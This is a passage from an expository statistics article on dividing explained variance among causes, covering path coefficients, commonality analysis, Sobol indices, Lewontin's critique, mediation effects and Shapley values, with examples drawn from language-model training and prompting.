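The last-in shares add up to far too little in one case and too much in the other, although they are the same numbers.

Offsetting causes also occur in real data. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* reports on 100 feral pigeons, weighed at regular intervals from shortly after birth until day 26. A bird's final weight is its weight on day 2 plus its growth in four periods of six days each. The five parts add up exactly to the final weight, so the equation has no remainder, and every coefficient in original units is 1. The squared path coefficients are

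- for weight on day 2, 0.014
- for growth in days 2–8, 0.255
- for growth in days 8–14, 0.437
- for growth in days 14–20, 0.584
- for growth in days 20–26, 0.385

The causes' separate variance shares add up to 1.675, or 167.5% of the variance in final weight. The ten covariance terms add up to −0.675, which brings the total back to 1. The largest of them, −0.244, is between growth in days 2–8 and growth in days 14–20. Birds that grew fast early tended to grow slowly later, so final weights varied less than they would have if growth in the two periods had been uncorrelated.

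The first-in shares for the same birds, calculated from these figures, add up to only about 0.62. They also rank the periods differently, because days 14–20 have the largest squared path coefficient but a first-in share of only about 0.15, compared with about 0.24 for days 8–14. Growth varied most in days 14–20, but much of that variation made up for earlier differences, so it predicts final weight less well than growth in days 8–14 does.

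A developer who adjusts fine-tuning to correct a base model's faults produces the same pattern. If the correction works well, both the fault and the correction will correlate only weakly with the final model's behaviour, so an outsider might conclude that neither had much influence.

### Multiplying each coefficient by a correlation

One repair is to give each factor the product of its path coefficient and its correlation with Y. In the invented example the products are

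- for D, 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37
- for S, 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28
- for P, 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09

These shares add up to exactly 0.74, and Wright showed in 1931 that shares calculated this way always add up. Multiplying the equation for Y by Y and averaging over all cases gives the variance of Y on the left. On the right, each factor contributes its coefficient times its correlation with Y. The method splits each covariance term in the equation of complete determination equally between its two factors, so D gets 0.25 + 0.12 and S gets 0.16 + 0.12.

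By 1934 some researchers were already using these products as shares, and Wright called the idea "tempting". The measure is now named after Hoffman, who proposed it in 1960, and Pratt, who defended it in 1987. Pratt listed properties that a measure of importance ought to have and showed that only this measure has them all. Suppose five kinds of pretraining text have equal effects and the same correlation with one another, and an analyst combines three of them into one factor and two into another. One of Pratt's properties is that the shares of the two factors should be in the ratio 3 to 2. If the correlations are all 0.6, the first-in shares are in a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

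That condition keeps the analyst's choice of groups from distorting the result, but Grömping finds it plausible only for uncorrelated factors, because the covariance between the two groups should affect how they share the variance.

The more common objection is that a share can be negative. If the correlation between D and S stays at −0.6 and the coefficient of S falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the covariance of S with Y is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.10, and the share of S is 0.2 × −0.10 = −0.02. The share of D is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, so the two shares still add up to the 0.17 that D and S explain together. But a negative share for S is hard to reconcile with the fact that S makes every model break rules more often, or with the fact that adding S to a regression that contains D raises the explained variance by about 0.03.

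Wolfle found a negative share in real data too, in a regression of sons' occupational status on their own education and their fathers' education and occupation. The regression explained 56% of the variance, and the products were about 10% for the son's education, 50% for the father's occupation and −4% for the father's education. Wolfle rejected the negative share because adding a factor to a regression cannot reduce the explained variance.

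The minus sign carries some information. If a common plan causes D and S, the differences in S reduce the differences in Y. Making all models alike in S would then raise the variance from these two factors from 0.17 to 0.25, because S would no longer offset D. The size of the share is still misleading, since −0.02 is neither this change nor any part of the explained variance.

A factor with a real effect can also have a share of zero. If the coefficient of S were 0.3, its covariance with Y would be 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so its share would also be zero, even though each unit of S would still raise rule-breaking by 0.3. This may be worse for an audit than a negative share, which an auditor would at least investigate.

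Most statisticians reject the measure. In *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores*, Zuber and Strimmer (2010) list two severe defects, which are that shares can be negative and that the measure's relationship to the original equation is unclear. Grömping reports that even its current advocates treat a negative share as a sign of something abnormal, and advise against drawing conclusions about importance until the analyst has found the cause.

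### Reporting the shared part separately

Commonality analysis avoids the dispute over how to divide the shared variance by leaving it undivided. Each factor keeps its last-in share as its unique part, and the method reports what several factors explain in common as a separate quantity. For two factors, the common part is the first-in share of either one minus its last-in share. In the invented example,

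- D alone explains 0.16
- S alone explains 0.1024
- D and S in common explain 0.5476 − 0.16 = 0.3876
- P alone explains 0.09

and the total is 0.74. Starting from S gives the same common part, 0.49 − 0.1024.

The covariance term of 0.24 is the variance that exists only because D and S vary together. The common part is larger because it also includes 36% of each factor's own square, which a regression could credit to either factor since each partly predicts the other.

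In Wolfle's data on schooling, the father's education uniquely explained 8% of the variance, his occupation uniquely explained 4%, and the common part was 19%. More than half of the explained variance therefore could not be assigned to either factor alone. Fathers with more education mostly had better jobs, so a survey of such families contains little information about what either factor would do without the other.

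The method becomes unwieldy with more factors, because every combination of factors gets its own common part. Five factors produce 31 parts, 26 of them common, and ten factors produce 1,023. Wolfle adds that in most real cases the common parts far outweigh the unique ones. Grömping's 2015 review leaves out the details of the method, on the grounds that such a fine breakdown adds little to a crude analysis.

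The common part can also be negative. When D and S have their original coefficients and a correlation of −0.6, it is 0.0676 − 0.16, or about −0.09. The two factors then explain more together than the sum of their first-in shares, because a regression that contains both can separate effects that partly offset each other.

### Sobol indices when inputs are correlated

All these methods assume a linear equation. Engineers who want to know which inputs of a complicated simulation matter most often use Sobol indices, which do not need that assumption. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, give the definitions. The first-order index of an input X is

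Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To find it, sort the cases by the value of X, take the average of Y at each value, and divide the variance of these averages by the variance of Y. The total-order index is

E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

An input's total-effect index measures how much Y still varies when all the other inputs are held fixed, averaged over the settings of those inputs. Other indices, for pairs and larger groups of inputs, measure interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

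If the inputs are independent, these indices divide the variance in a unique way. The first-order indices and the indices for pairs and larger groups are never negative and add up to 1. An input's total-order index is at least as large as its first-order index, because it also includes every interaction that involves the input.

The same formulas can be applied to correlated inputs, but the results lose this meaning. According to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), which applies the first-order index to composite scores, the index reduces to the squared correlation when the relationship is linear, which makes it the first-in share. In the invented example, if all the variables are normally distributed, the total-order index is the last-in share. D's total-order index, 0.16, is therefore smaller than its first-order index, 0.55. If e counts as an input, as the method requires, the first-order indices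 add up to 1.39 and the total-order indices to 0.61. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps warn that the first-order sum can exceed 1 and the total-order sum can fall below 1 when inputs are correlated.

The index for a pair of inputs can be even more misleading. It is the variance that the two explain together, minus the first-order variance of each. For D and S, it is 0.65 − 0.5476 − 0.49 ≈ −0.39. Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* that the complete set of indices still adds up to 1 when inputs are dependent, but some of them can be negative.

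A negative index at least shows that something is wrong, but correlated inputs can also produce a positive one. With a correlation of −0.6, the index for the pair is (0.17 − 0.0676 − 0.01) / 0.52, or about 0.18. An analyst who assumed the inputs were independent would report that an interaction between pretraining data and fine-tuning explains 18% of the variance. The equation contains no interaction, since a unit of D adds 0.5 to Y regardless of S.

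Broto and colleagues describe several remedies. The simplest is to treat correlated inputs as a single input. In the example, D and S then form a training group with an index of 0.65, while P has an index of 0.09 and the remainder has 0.26. The group, P and the remainder are independent of one another, so their indices add up to 1 and none can be negative. The method cannot divide the 0.65 between pretraining and fine-tuning, but an auditor doesn't need that division to tell whether training or prompting accounts for more of the differences.

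Other remedies try to separate the inputs. One divides each first-order index into correlated and uncorrelated parts, but it works only for linear models. Another transforms the dependent inputs into independent ones and calculates indices for those. In the example, it could replace S with the part of S that D does not predict, but this new input is no longer the amount of fine-tuning that the developer chose.

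### Reading a claim about percentages

Readers who are told that a factor explains some percentage of a behaviour need to know which share the figure is. In the invented example, an analyst could truthfully report that pretraining data explain 55% of the variance in rule-breaking (the first-in share), 37% (the product of coefficient and correlation), 25% (the squared path coefficient) or 16% (the last-in share). Dividing by the explained variance instead of the total raises the 55% to 74%.

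The first-in share of D measures how well someone could predict a model's behaviour from its pretraining data alone. An outsider who wants to screen models by their data needs this share. The last-in share measures how much worse a prediction based on all three factors would become without D. A researcher who already has the other two factors and is deciding whether to pay for a measurement of D needs this one. The squared path coefficient is the variance that D would produce if developers varied it as much as they do now but independently of everything else.

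Wolfle draws the stricter conclusion that, because the explained variance has no unique division, it has no meaningful one, and researchers should report regression coefficients instead. This advice suits a developer who is planning a change, but it goes too far as a general rule, because researchers also have legitimate questions about prediction and about differences between models that they cannot answer from a coefficient alone. Wolfle's objection does hold against anyone who presents first-in or last-in shares as parts that add up to the explained variance.

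The ranking of causes is sometimes more reliable than their percentages. Grömping compared many measures of importance on data from 182 Swiss provinces, with five factors that might explain differences in fertility. Leaving aside the order-dependent shares, education came first on every measure. Army examination results came second on most, but their share varied greatly from measure to measure. Even the ranking can change, as it did in the pigeon example.

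Published studies often use other names for these shares. A first-in share may appear as a squared correlation or as the R² of a regression with one factor. A last-in share may appear as a squared semipartial correlation, as the "usefulness" of a factor, or as a Type III sum of squares divided by the total. If a study doesn't name its shares, the reader can add them up and compare the sum with R². A sum well above or below R² means the shares do not divide R² among the factors. A sum equal to R² is less informative, because shares that depend on the order of entry also add up to R².

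## What changes when causes interact

So far, the shares have failed to add up because D and S are correlated. The causes in the invented example do not interact, but causes that do can be just as hard to separate, even when they are independent. For instance, a model may learn a habit in fine-tuning that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue, so neither the fine-tuning nor the cue produces the behaviour alone.

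### A behaviour that needs two causes

For this case, let S be 1 for models with the fine-tuning and 0 for those without it, and let P be 1 for prompts with the cue and 0 for those without it. The behaviour score is Y = S × P, which is 1 only when both the fine-tuning and the cue are present. Half the models have the fine-tuning, half the prompts contain the cue, and a tester pairs models with prompts at random.

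The behaviour appears in a quarter of cases, so the variance of Y is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Models with the fine-tuning have an average score of 1/2, and models without it have an average of 0. The variance of these averages is 1/16, so S alone explains a third of the total. The same calculation gives a third for P. The remaining third is the interaction, the variance left after subtracting the average effects of S and P from every case.

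The interaction, like the covariance term of D and S, belongs to neither factor alone, but it distorts the shares in the opposite direction. The first-in shares of S and P are 1/3 each and add up to 2/3. If the regression allows for the interaction, the last-in shares are 2/3 each and add up to 4/3, because whichever factor enters last is credited with the interaction. The order of entry therefore matters even though S and P are uncorrelated.

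The shares also depend on how common each factor is. If a fraction s of models have the fine-tuning and a fraction p of prompts contain the cue, the shares are

- for S, p(1 − s) / (1 − sp)
- for P, s(1 − p) / (1 − sp)
- for the interaction, (1 − s)(1 − p) / (1 − sp)

With the fine-tuning still in half the models, these formulas give:

| Prompts with the cue | Share of S | Share of P | Share of the interaction |
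|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The models are identical in every row, but fine-tuning will explain nearly all the variation for a tester who puts the cue in most prompts and very little for one who samples ordinary conversations, where the cue is rare. In the last row, the cue's share is zero, although no model would show the behaviour without it.

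### Lewontin's argument against variance shares

Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in 1974. The analysis of variance splits an individual's deviation from the population mean into the average deviation of everyone with the same genes, the average deviation of everyone in the same environment, an interaction, and a remainder. Lewontin called the analysis local because these averages depend on who is in the population. A different mix of environments can therefore change the variance that the analysis assigns to genes.

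He thought scientists should instead study the norm of reaction, which lists the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. The list for the habit and its cue has three zeros and a one, whatever the frequencies are. Someone who knows the norm of reaction and the frequencies can calculate the shares, but nobody can recover the norm of reaction from the shares alone.

When causes interact, a cause that varies and has large effects can still account for very little of the variance. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, imagine two plant genotypes growing at three temperatures. The first genotype reaches heights of 5, 10 and 15, and the second reaches 27, 20 and 13. The total variance is 49.7, of which genotype accounts for 25, temperature for 0.7 and the interaction for 24. Temperature's share is only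 about 1%, although it triples the height of one genotype and roughly halves that of the other, because these opposite effects nearly cancel when averaged across genotypes.

Fixing a factor at one value can change the total variance by an amount different from the factor's share, and Lewontin pointed out that it can even increase the variance. In the example with equal frequencies, putting the cue in every prompt raises the variance of Y from 3/16 to 1/4, because half the cases then show the behaviour. Removing the cue from every prompt lowers the variance to 0. The average of the two changes is a fall of 1/16, which equals the variance that P explains alone, but neither way of fixing the cue produces that fall.

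Lewontin allowed one exception, for cases where the effects of genes and environments simply add. He held that the analysis can then describe how the causes work in any population. This is true of the effects, but each cause's percentage share of the variance can still change from one population to another. In the earlier example, doubling the spread of prompt pressure quadrupled its contribution to the variance, even though there was no interaction.

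He also warned that a small measured interaction doesn't show that effects add. When 99% of prompts contain the cue, the interaction accounts for only 1% of the variance, yet the behaviour still requires both causes. Few scientists had measured real norms of reaction, but Lewontin plotted some from an earlier experiment on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so the genotype that survived best at one temperature often did not at another.

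Another complaint was that the analysis measures genes and environments only through their effects on the trait. Similarly, an analyst can find that the choice of base model explains much of the variance in leaderboard scores without measuring anything about the base models' data. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors. This makes it look easier than it is to trace differences between varieties and locations to the particular genes or conditions responsible.

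*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) describes the political background to the dispute. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had noted that IQ was highly heritable among white people, meaning that genetic differences were associated with a large share of its variance. He inferred that genes largely caused the difference in average IQ between Black and white Americans. Lewontin replied in 1970 with examples from plants. If two populations differ genetically but each is genetically uniform, a trait's heritability is zero within each, while the average difference between them can be entirely genetic. Heritability can also be 100% within each population while the difference between them is entirely environmental.

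The same mistake can happen with a family of models built on one base model, because their shared pretraining may still explain the whole difference between that family and another.

### What the shares can still tell us

Lewontin wanted scientists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Several philosophers have since defended these quantities, within limits. Lu and Bourrat agree that the shares are local, but think it legitimate to ask how far the actual differences in one cause explain the actual variation in a particular population. If the causes are independent and their effects add, Lu and Bourrat interpret the genetic share causally, as how much the variance would fall if everyone had the same genotype.

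When causes interact, the fall in variance from giving every plant the same genotype depends on which genotype it is. The heights in the plant example imply that the variance falls by 33 if every plant gets the first genotype and by 17 if every plant gets the second. The average is 25, which is the amount the analysis of variance assigns to genotype. An analyst with a causal model can report the two figures separately, which is more useful than reporting the average.

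*Heritability and Etiology* (Egeland, 2023) makes the weaker claim that a heritability above zero raises the probability that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait. The argument assumes that genes and environments are not strongly correlated and do not interact much. It seems correct, but it helps developers little, because they already know that training affects behaviour and want to know how much.

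Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, sides with Lewontin (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance). He defines the strength of a cause as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a baseline that the investigator chooses, and W is the background conditions, which stay the same. The stage effect has this form, with the skipped stage as its baseline.

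Northcott illustrates the difference with imaginary plants that vary in breed and fertiliser. The analysis of variance attributes 36 times as much variation to fertiliser as to breed. Suppose a farmer can either raise the proportion of plants that get the best fertiliser from a third to 40%, or switch entirely to the best breed. Changing the fertiliser adds 3 units to the average height and changing the breed adds 5, so the farmer should change the breed. If the fertiliser change were larger and the breed change smaller, changing the fertiliser would be the better choice.

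Strengths defined this way do not have to add up to Y. When the habit appears, removing the cue would lower Y from 1 to 0, and so would removing the fine-tuning. Each cause therefore has a strength of 1, and the two strengths sum to 2, although Y is only 1. Northcott's measure suits a developer choosing what to change. The variance shares remain useful for describing why the results in a given set of tests differ, provided whoever reports them also says how the tester chose the models and prompts.

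### A training edit that changed what a prompt did

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an interaction between training data and prompts in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. People often tell a language model to think "step by step" to make it write out its reasoning. The researchers tested whether training could give an arbitrary phrase the same effect. They edited the mid-training data of Olmo-3-7B, a fully open model. Mid-training follows the main part of pretraining and uses a more selective mix of data.

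The team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training data. They trained the model on 10 billion tokens and then gave it mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test, with one phrase or the other in the prompt. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Mid-training data | "Think step by step" | "Think duck duck goose" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 6% |
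| Edited | 15% | 17% |

The data edit raised accuracy by 11 points with the new phrase and by 3 points with the old one. If the four combinations are equally common, the data edit explains 71% of the variance among these four averages, the prompt 6% and the interaction 23%. If nine in ten prompts used the new phrase, the data edit's share would rise to about 94%.

The old phrase kept working even though the edited data no longer contained it. A related experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the same data, then supplied the first word of the model's answer. The runs shared a starting checkpoint, recipe, data order and seed, so the edit was the only difference between them. When the answer began with "Chicken", accuracy was 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data. When it began with "Okay", accuracy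 was still 38.3% after the edit. "Okay" had already improved accuracy before mid-training, which may explain why removing it from the mid-training data did not cancel its effect.

The edit did stop the model from producing the old opening unprompted, cutting its probability from 0.15 to about one in two million. Training data can therefore change both how the model is likely to begin an answer and how it continues from a given opening.

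### Direct and indirect effects without linear equations

Path coefficients can separate such routes only if the equations are linear. When causes interact, no single number gives the strength of an arrow, because that strength depends on the other causes. Statisticians instead compare outcomes under different settings of the cause. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, credits the standard definitions to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001.

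Suppose pretraining data D affect fine-tuning S, and both affect the behaviour score. Let Y(1, S(0)) be the score of a model that has the data but gets the fine-tuning it would have had without them. The other combinations follow the same pattern. Averaged over all models,

- the total effect is Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0))
- the natural direct effect is Y(1, S(0)) − Y(0, S(0))
- the natural indirect effect is Y(0, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0))

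In the linear example where D causes S, these definitions give 0.74, 0.5 and 0.24, the same figures as the tracing rules.

When causes interact, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total. Suppose the behaviour occurs exactly when D and S are both present. Developers use S in 20% of models without D and in 70% of models with D. Adding D raises the rate of the behaviour from 0 to 70%, so the total effect is 0.7. The natural direct effect is 0.2, because 20% of the models would have had S anyway. The natural indirect effect is zero, because a change in fine-tuning has no effect on a model without D.

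The missing 0.5 comes from models that need both changes. An analyst can recover it by measuring the indirect effect with D present, as Y(1, S(1)) − Y(1, S(0)) = 0.5. The analyst can just as legitimately leave the indirect effect at zero and measure the direct effect with the later fine-tuning in place, as Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(1)) = 0.7. Both pairs of effects add up to 0.7 and differ only in which effect includes the interaction.

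An experimenter can sometimes make one stage of a language model's response happen as if the model had been trained differently. Nobody can observe the equivalent in a person who takes a drug, because their body would have to respond at one stage as if they hadn't taken it. Wang and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning improves Olmo-3-7B at mathematics. The base model solved 42% of the MATH-500 problems, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. In the team's own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the most effective opening word from 0.14 to 0.65. When the base model continued an opening that the trained model had generated, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

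In the notation above, the training stage is the cause and the opening is the mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Nearly all the gain in accuracy was an indirect effect through the opening. This result applies to reinforcement learning on a base model that has not been fine-tuned first, and the team warns that longer training sequences may add abilities that an opening alone cannot bring out.

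### Why some indirect effects cannot be calculated

When there are several mediators, a path-specific effect is the result of changing the cause along one route while leaving it unchanged along the others. Ordinary data are often not enough to calculate this effect, because the cause may affect a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, the pretraining data may affect a tendency of the base model that influences both the developers' choice of fine-tuning and the final behaviour.

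Suppose 50% of base models trained on the rule-breaking stories have a rule-breaking habit, compared with 20% of base models trained without them. Developers fine-tune a model to get results regardless of method exactly when they see the habit. The final model breaks rules exactly when it has both the habit and this fine-tuning. The total effect of the stories is therefore 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points.

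To isolate the route through fine-tuning, imagine keeping the stories and whatever habit they produce, but giving each model the fine-tuning it would have received without the stories. Such a model breaks rules only if it has the habit with the stories and would also have had it without them. The percentage of models that meet this condition is unknown:

- If the stories never remove the habit, 20% of models meet the condition, and the effect through fine-tuning is 50 − 20 = 30 points.
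- If the stories remove the habit from every model that would have had it and give it to others instead, no model meets the condition, and the effect is 50 points.

Both possibilities lead to the same 50% and 20%. If each model is trained only one way, a lab cannot tell the two possibilities apart however many models it trains, even if it assigns the stories at random.

A variable like the habit is known as a "recanting witness", a term used in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021). The calculation requires it to have one value on the route to fine-tuning and another on the direct route to behaviour, like a witness who changes their testimony. A lab could sometimes solve the problem by training the same starting checkpoint with and without the stories, using the same seed, and comparing the habits of each pair of models. Doctors cannot do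 this because a patient cannot be both treated and untreated.

One popular alternative in medicine gives each case a random value of the mediator, drawn from the mediator's distribution at a chosen level of the cause. Díaz points out that this method has a serious flaw, which Miles described in 2022. It can indicate an effect through the mediator even if the cause does not act through the mediator in any individual.

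Díaz proposes changing the information that passes along an arrow while leaving the cause itself alone. Social scientists do something similar when they send employers job applications with randomly varied names, which changes what employers learn about an applicant without changing anyone's race or gender. In the causal graph, Díaz replaces the signal along chosen arrows with a random draw from the distribution of the cause. The resulting measures are zero when the route is inactive, but they describe how a system works and do not predict the result of an action someone could take.

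Gong and Zhu also change what passes along a route, but they redraw the chance events for the altered history independently of the original ones. In the example, the habit would then be present in both histories in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases, so the effect through fine-tuning would be 40 points. This answer is definite, but it addresses a different question because it no longer compares two possible histories of the same model.

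### Dividing a covariance without linear equations

Wright's tracing rules include routes that run backwards through a common cause, but natural effects leave them out. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models*, extend Wright's method to equations of any form. Their formula divides the covariance between a cause X and an outcome Y among all the permitted routes between them.

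First, choose a reference value x* and imagine setting X to it in every case. Let Y* be the outcome that would follow. The covariance then has two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y − Y*) + Cov(X, Y*)

The first part is causal, because Y − Y* is the change in the outcome caused by the difference between X and x*. Y* no longer responds to X, so any covariance in the second part must come from common causes rather than an effect of X.

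In the linear example where D causes S, the covariance of S with Y is 0.70. Setting S to any fixed value leaves a covariance of 0.30, which comes from D. The other 0.40 is the causal part. The tracing rules give the same two numbers.

When causes interact, the division into causal and non-causal parts depends on the reference value. Suppose again that D and S are each present or absent, and that the behaviour needs both. Half the models have D. Of these, 80% have S, compared with 20% of the others, so the correlation between D and S is 0.6 as before. The covariance of S with Y is 0.20. If the reference value is S absent, Y* is zero for every model and the whole 0.20 is causal. If the reference value is S present, Y* equals D, whose covariance with S is 0.15, so only 0.05 is causal. Zhang and Bareinboim suggest that analysts who don't want to choose can draw the reference value at random from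 the distribution of X. Here, this gives a causal part of 0.125 and a non-causal part of 0.075.

An analyst can divide the causal part further by switching the causal routes to the reference value one at a time and recording how much the covariance changes at each step. The pieces always add up to the causal part, but when causes interact, the size of each piece can depend on the switching order.

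A covariance is also hard to explain to a developer. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) instead divides the observed difference between two groups. In the same example, 80% of models with S show the behaviour, compared with none of those without it. If developers gave S to every model, 50% would show the behaviour, and if they removed it from every model, none would. The total effect of S is therefore 50 percentage points, and the other 30 points of the observed difference arise because models with S are more likely to also have D. When there are several common causes, the paper divides this non-causal part among them one at a time, starting with the earliest in the graph.

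## How Shapley values divide explained variance

What a factor adds to the explained variance depends on which factors are already in the regression, and analysts often have no good reason to prefer one order of entry to another. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of how to divide a team's joint earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. His solution gives each member the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join.

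Suppose Ann can earn 10 alone, Ben can earn 20 alone, and together they earn 50. If Ann joins first, she adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben joins first, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. On average over the two orders, Ann adds 20 and Ben adds 30, which sum to 50.

### The formula and its axioms

Game theorists call the members players and any group of them a coalition. The worth v of a coalition is what it can earn by itself, and the empty coalition has a worth of zero. With n players there are n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The Shapley value of player i is

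φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

The sum runs over all the orders, and B is the set of players who come before i in each one. Many orders have the same B and differ only in how the players before or after i are arranged. If B has b members, there are b!(n − b − 1)! such orders, so the same value comes from a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [b!(n − b − 1)!/n!] × [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all of the following axioms, as Owen and Prieur (2016) set out in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*:

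- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the whole team.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the worth is the sum of two separate worths, each player's value is the sum of their values for the two.

To divide variance, let the factors be the players, and let the worth of a group of factors be the variance that they explain together. In a linear equation with a standardised outcome, this is the R² of a regression on those factors alone. The resulting value is a factor's Shapley share. The invented example has three factors and therefore six orders:

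| Order of entry | D adds | S adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, S, P | 0.5476 | 0.1024 | 0.09 |
| D, P, S | 0.5476 | 0.1024 | 0.09 |
| P, D, S | 0.5476 | 0.1024 | 0.09 |
| S, D, P | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| S, P, D | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| P, S, D | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.3538 | 0.2962 | 0.09 |

D enters before S in half of the orders, so its share is (0.5476 + 0.16)/2 = 0.3538. The share of S is (0.49 + 0.1024)/2 = 0.2962, and P gets 0.09 in every order. The three shares add up to 0.74, the variance that the factors explain together. Shapley shares always add up to the total explained variance, because in each order the explained variance goes from zero to that total, and each step is credited to one factor.

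A Shapley share also cannot be negative, because learning the value of another factor never makes the best possible prediction worse. Multiplying each coefficient by the factor's correlation with the outcome can produce negative shares. It gave S a share of −0.02 when S had a coefficient of 0.2 and a correlation of −0.6 with D. The Shapley share of S in the same case is (0.01 + 0.0256)/2, or about 0.018.

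With two correlated factors the methods are otherwise close. Grömping shows that each factor's Shapley share consists of its own squared coefficient, half of the covariance term, and a transfer from the factor with the larger square to the one with the smaller. For D this is

0.25 + 0.12 − 0.0162 = 0.3538

The transfer between two factors is half their squared correlation times the difference between their squared standardised coefficients, so it grows as the factors become more correlated. Two perfectly correlated factors get equal shares. Grömping regards this levelling as a precaution, since strongly correlated data provide little evidence about which factor is responsible for the effect.

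### From regression to any kind of model

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging over orders in a 1980 statistics textbook, without mentioning Shapley, and statisticians now call the measure LMG after them. According to Grömping, its original justification was rather ad hoc. Researchers in other fields reinvented it as "hierarchical partitioning" in 1991 and as part of "dominance analysis" in 1993. Stufken noticed in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning was the Shapley value, but two other researchers derived the measure again from game theory in 2001.

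In 2014, Art Owen extended the idea from regressions to functions of any form with independent inputs. Each factor gets the variance it explains alone plus an equal share of the variance from every interaction it takes part in. For the habit that needs both a certain fine-tuning and a certain cue, each present half the time, the Shapley shares are 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 each. If only 10% of prompts contain the cue, the fine-tuning gets 29% and the cue 71%. If 90% contain it, the shares are 86% and 14%. Lewontin's objection that variance shares are local therefore applies to Shapley shares too.

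*Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) applied Owen's measure to correlated inputs and named it the "Shapley effect". Owen and Prieur then showed that it still works where an earlier extension of the analysis of variance fails, for example when some combinations of inputs never occur. In their example, a sea turtle's weight is explained by whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs, and no turtle is both. Collections of language models have similar gaps, because there are many combinations of pretraining data and fine-tuning that developers have never tried.

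In the invented example, every Shapley share lies between the factor's first-in and last-in shares. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that a share can fall outside this range when correlation and interaction occur together. The paper uses the equation Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated and X₂ is independent of both. If all three are standardised and the correlation is 0.7, X₃ explains 0.49 units of variance when it enters first and 0.51 when it enters last, but its Shapley share is 0.58. The share is higher because X₃ adds 1.49 units when it enters after X₂ and before X₁, where it accounts for the whole interaction and for part of X₁'s effect through their correlation. The 0.58 alone does not show how much comes from the interaction and how much from the correlation.

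### Estimating the shares

An exact calculation needs the explained variance of every coalition of factors. Each new factor doubles the number of coalitions, so thirty factors have more than a billion. Going through every order in which the factors can be added is even slower. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduced the computational burden for k factors from k! × k to 2ᵏ, or from about 36 million to about 1,000 for ten factors.

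Relative weights, which Johnson published in 2000, are a fast approximation to Shapley shares for linear regressions. The method replaces the correlated factors with the most similar set of uncorrelated ones, finds the variance that each of these explains, and divides that variance among the original factors in proportion to their squared correlations with the replacements. The result equals the Shapley share when there are two factors and is usually close when there are more. Critics argued in 2014 that the theory behind the method was flawed and that people should stop using it, but Chang and Chen defend it as one of several valid approximations, regardless of the original reasoning.

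A more general shortcut is to draw some orders at random and average over those. When the explained variances must themselves come from running a simulation, the number of runs is

N + m(d − 1)ab

where N is the number of runs used to estimate the total variance, m is the number of orders and d is the number of inputs. Each step in an order requires an average of conditional variances, with a settings of the known inputs and b runs at each setting. Iooss and Prieur drew 120,000 orders for a test function with three inputs, which took 730,000 runs. That is easy for a formula and impossible if each run means training a language model.

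Engineers whose simulations take a lot of computing therefore fit a surrogate, a quick statistical approximation, to a limited number of real runs and calculate the shares from the surrogate. When Iooss and Prieur fitted surrogates to 50, 100 and 200 runs of the test function, their predictive accuracy was 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98 (1 is perfect), and only the surrogate based on 200 runs gave satisfactory shares. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) adds confidence intervals that allow for errors in both the sampling and the surrogate.

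Analysts who work with existing models don't need new runs, but they still need enough models. Confidence intervals for regression shares usually come from the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. In some of Grömping's simulations, these intervals missed the true share about twice as often as they should have.

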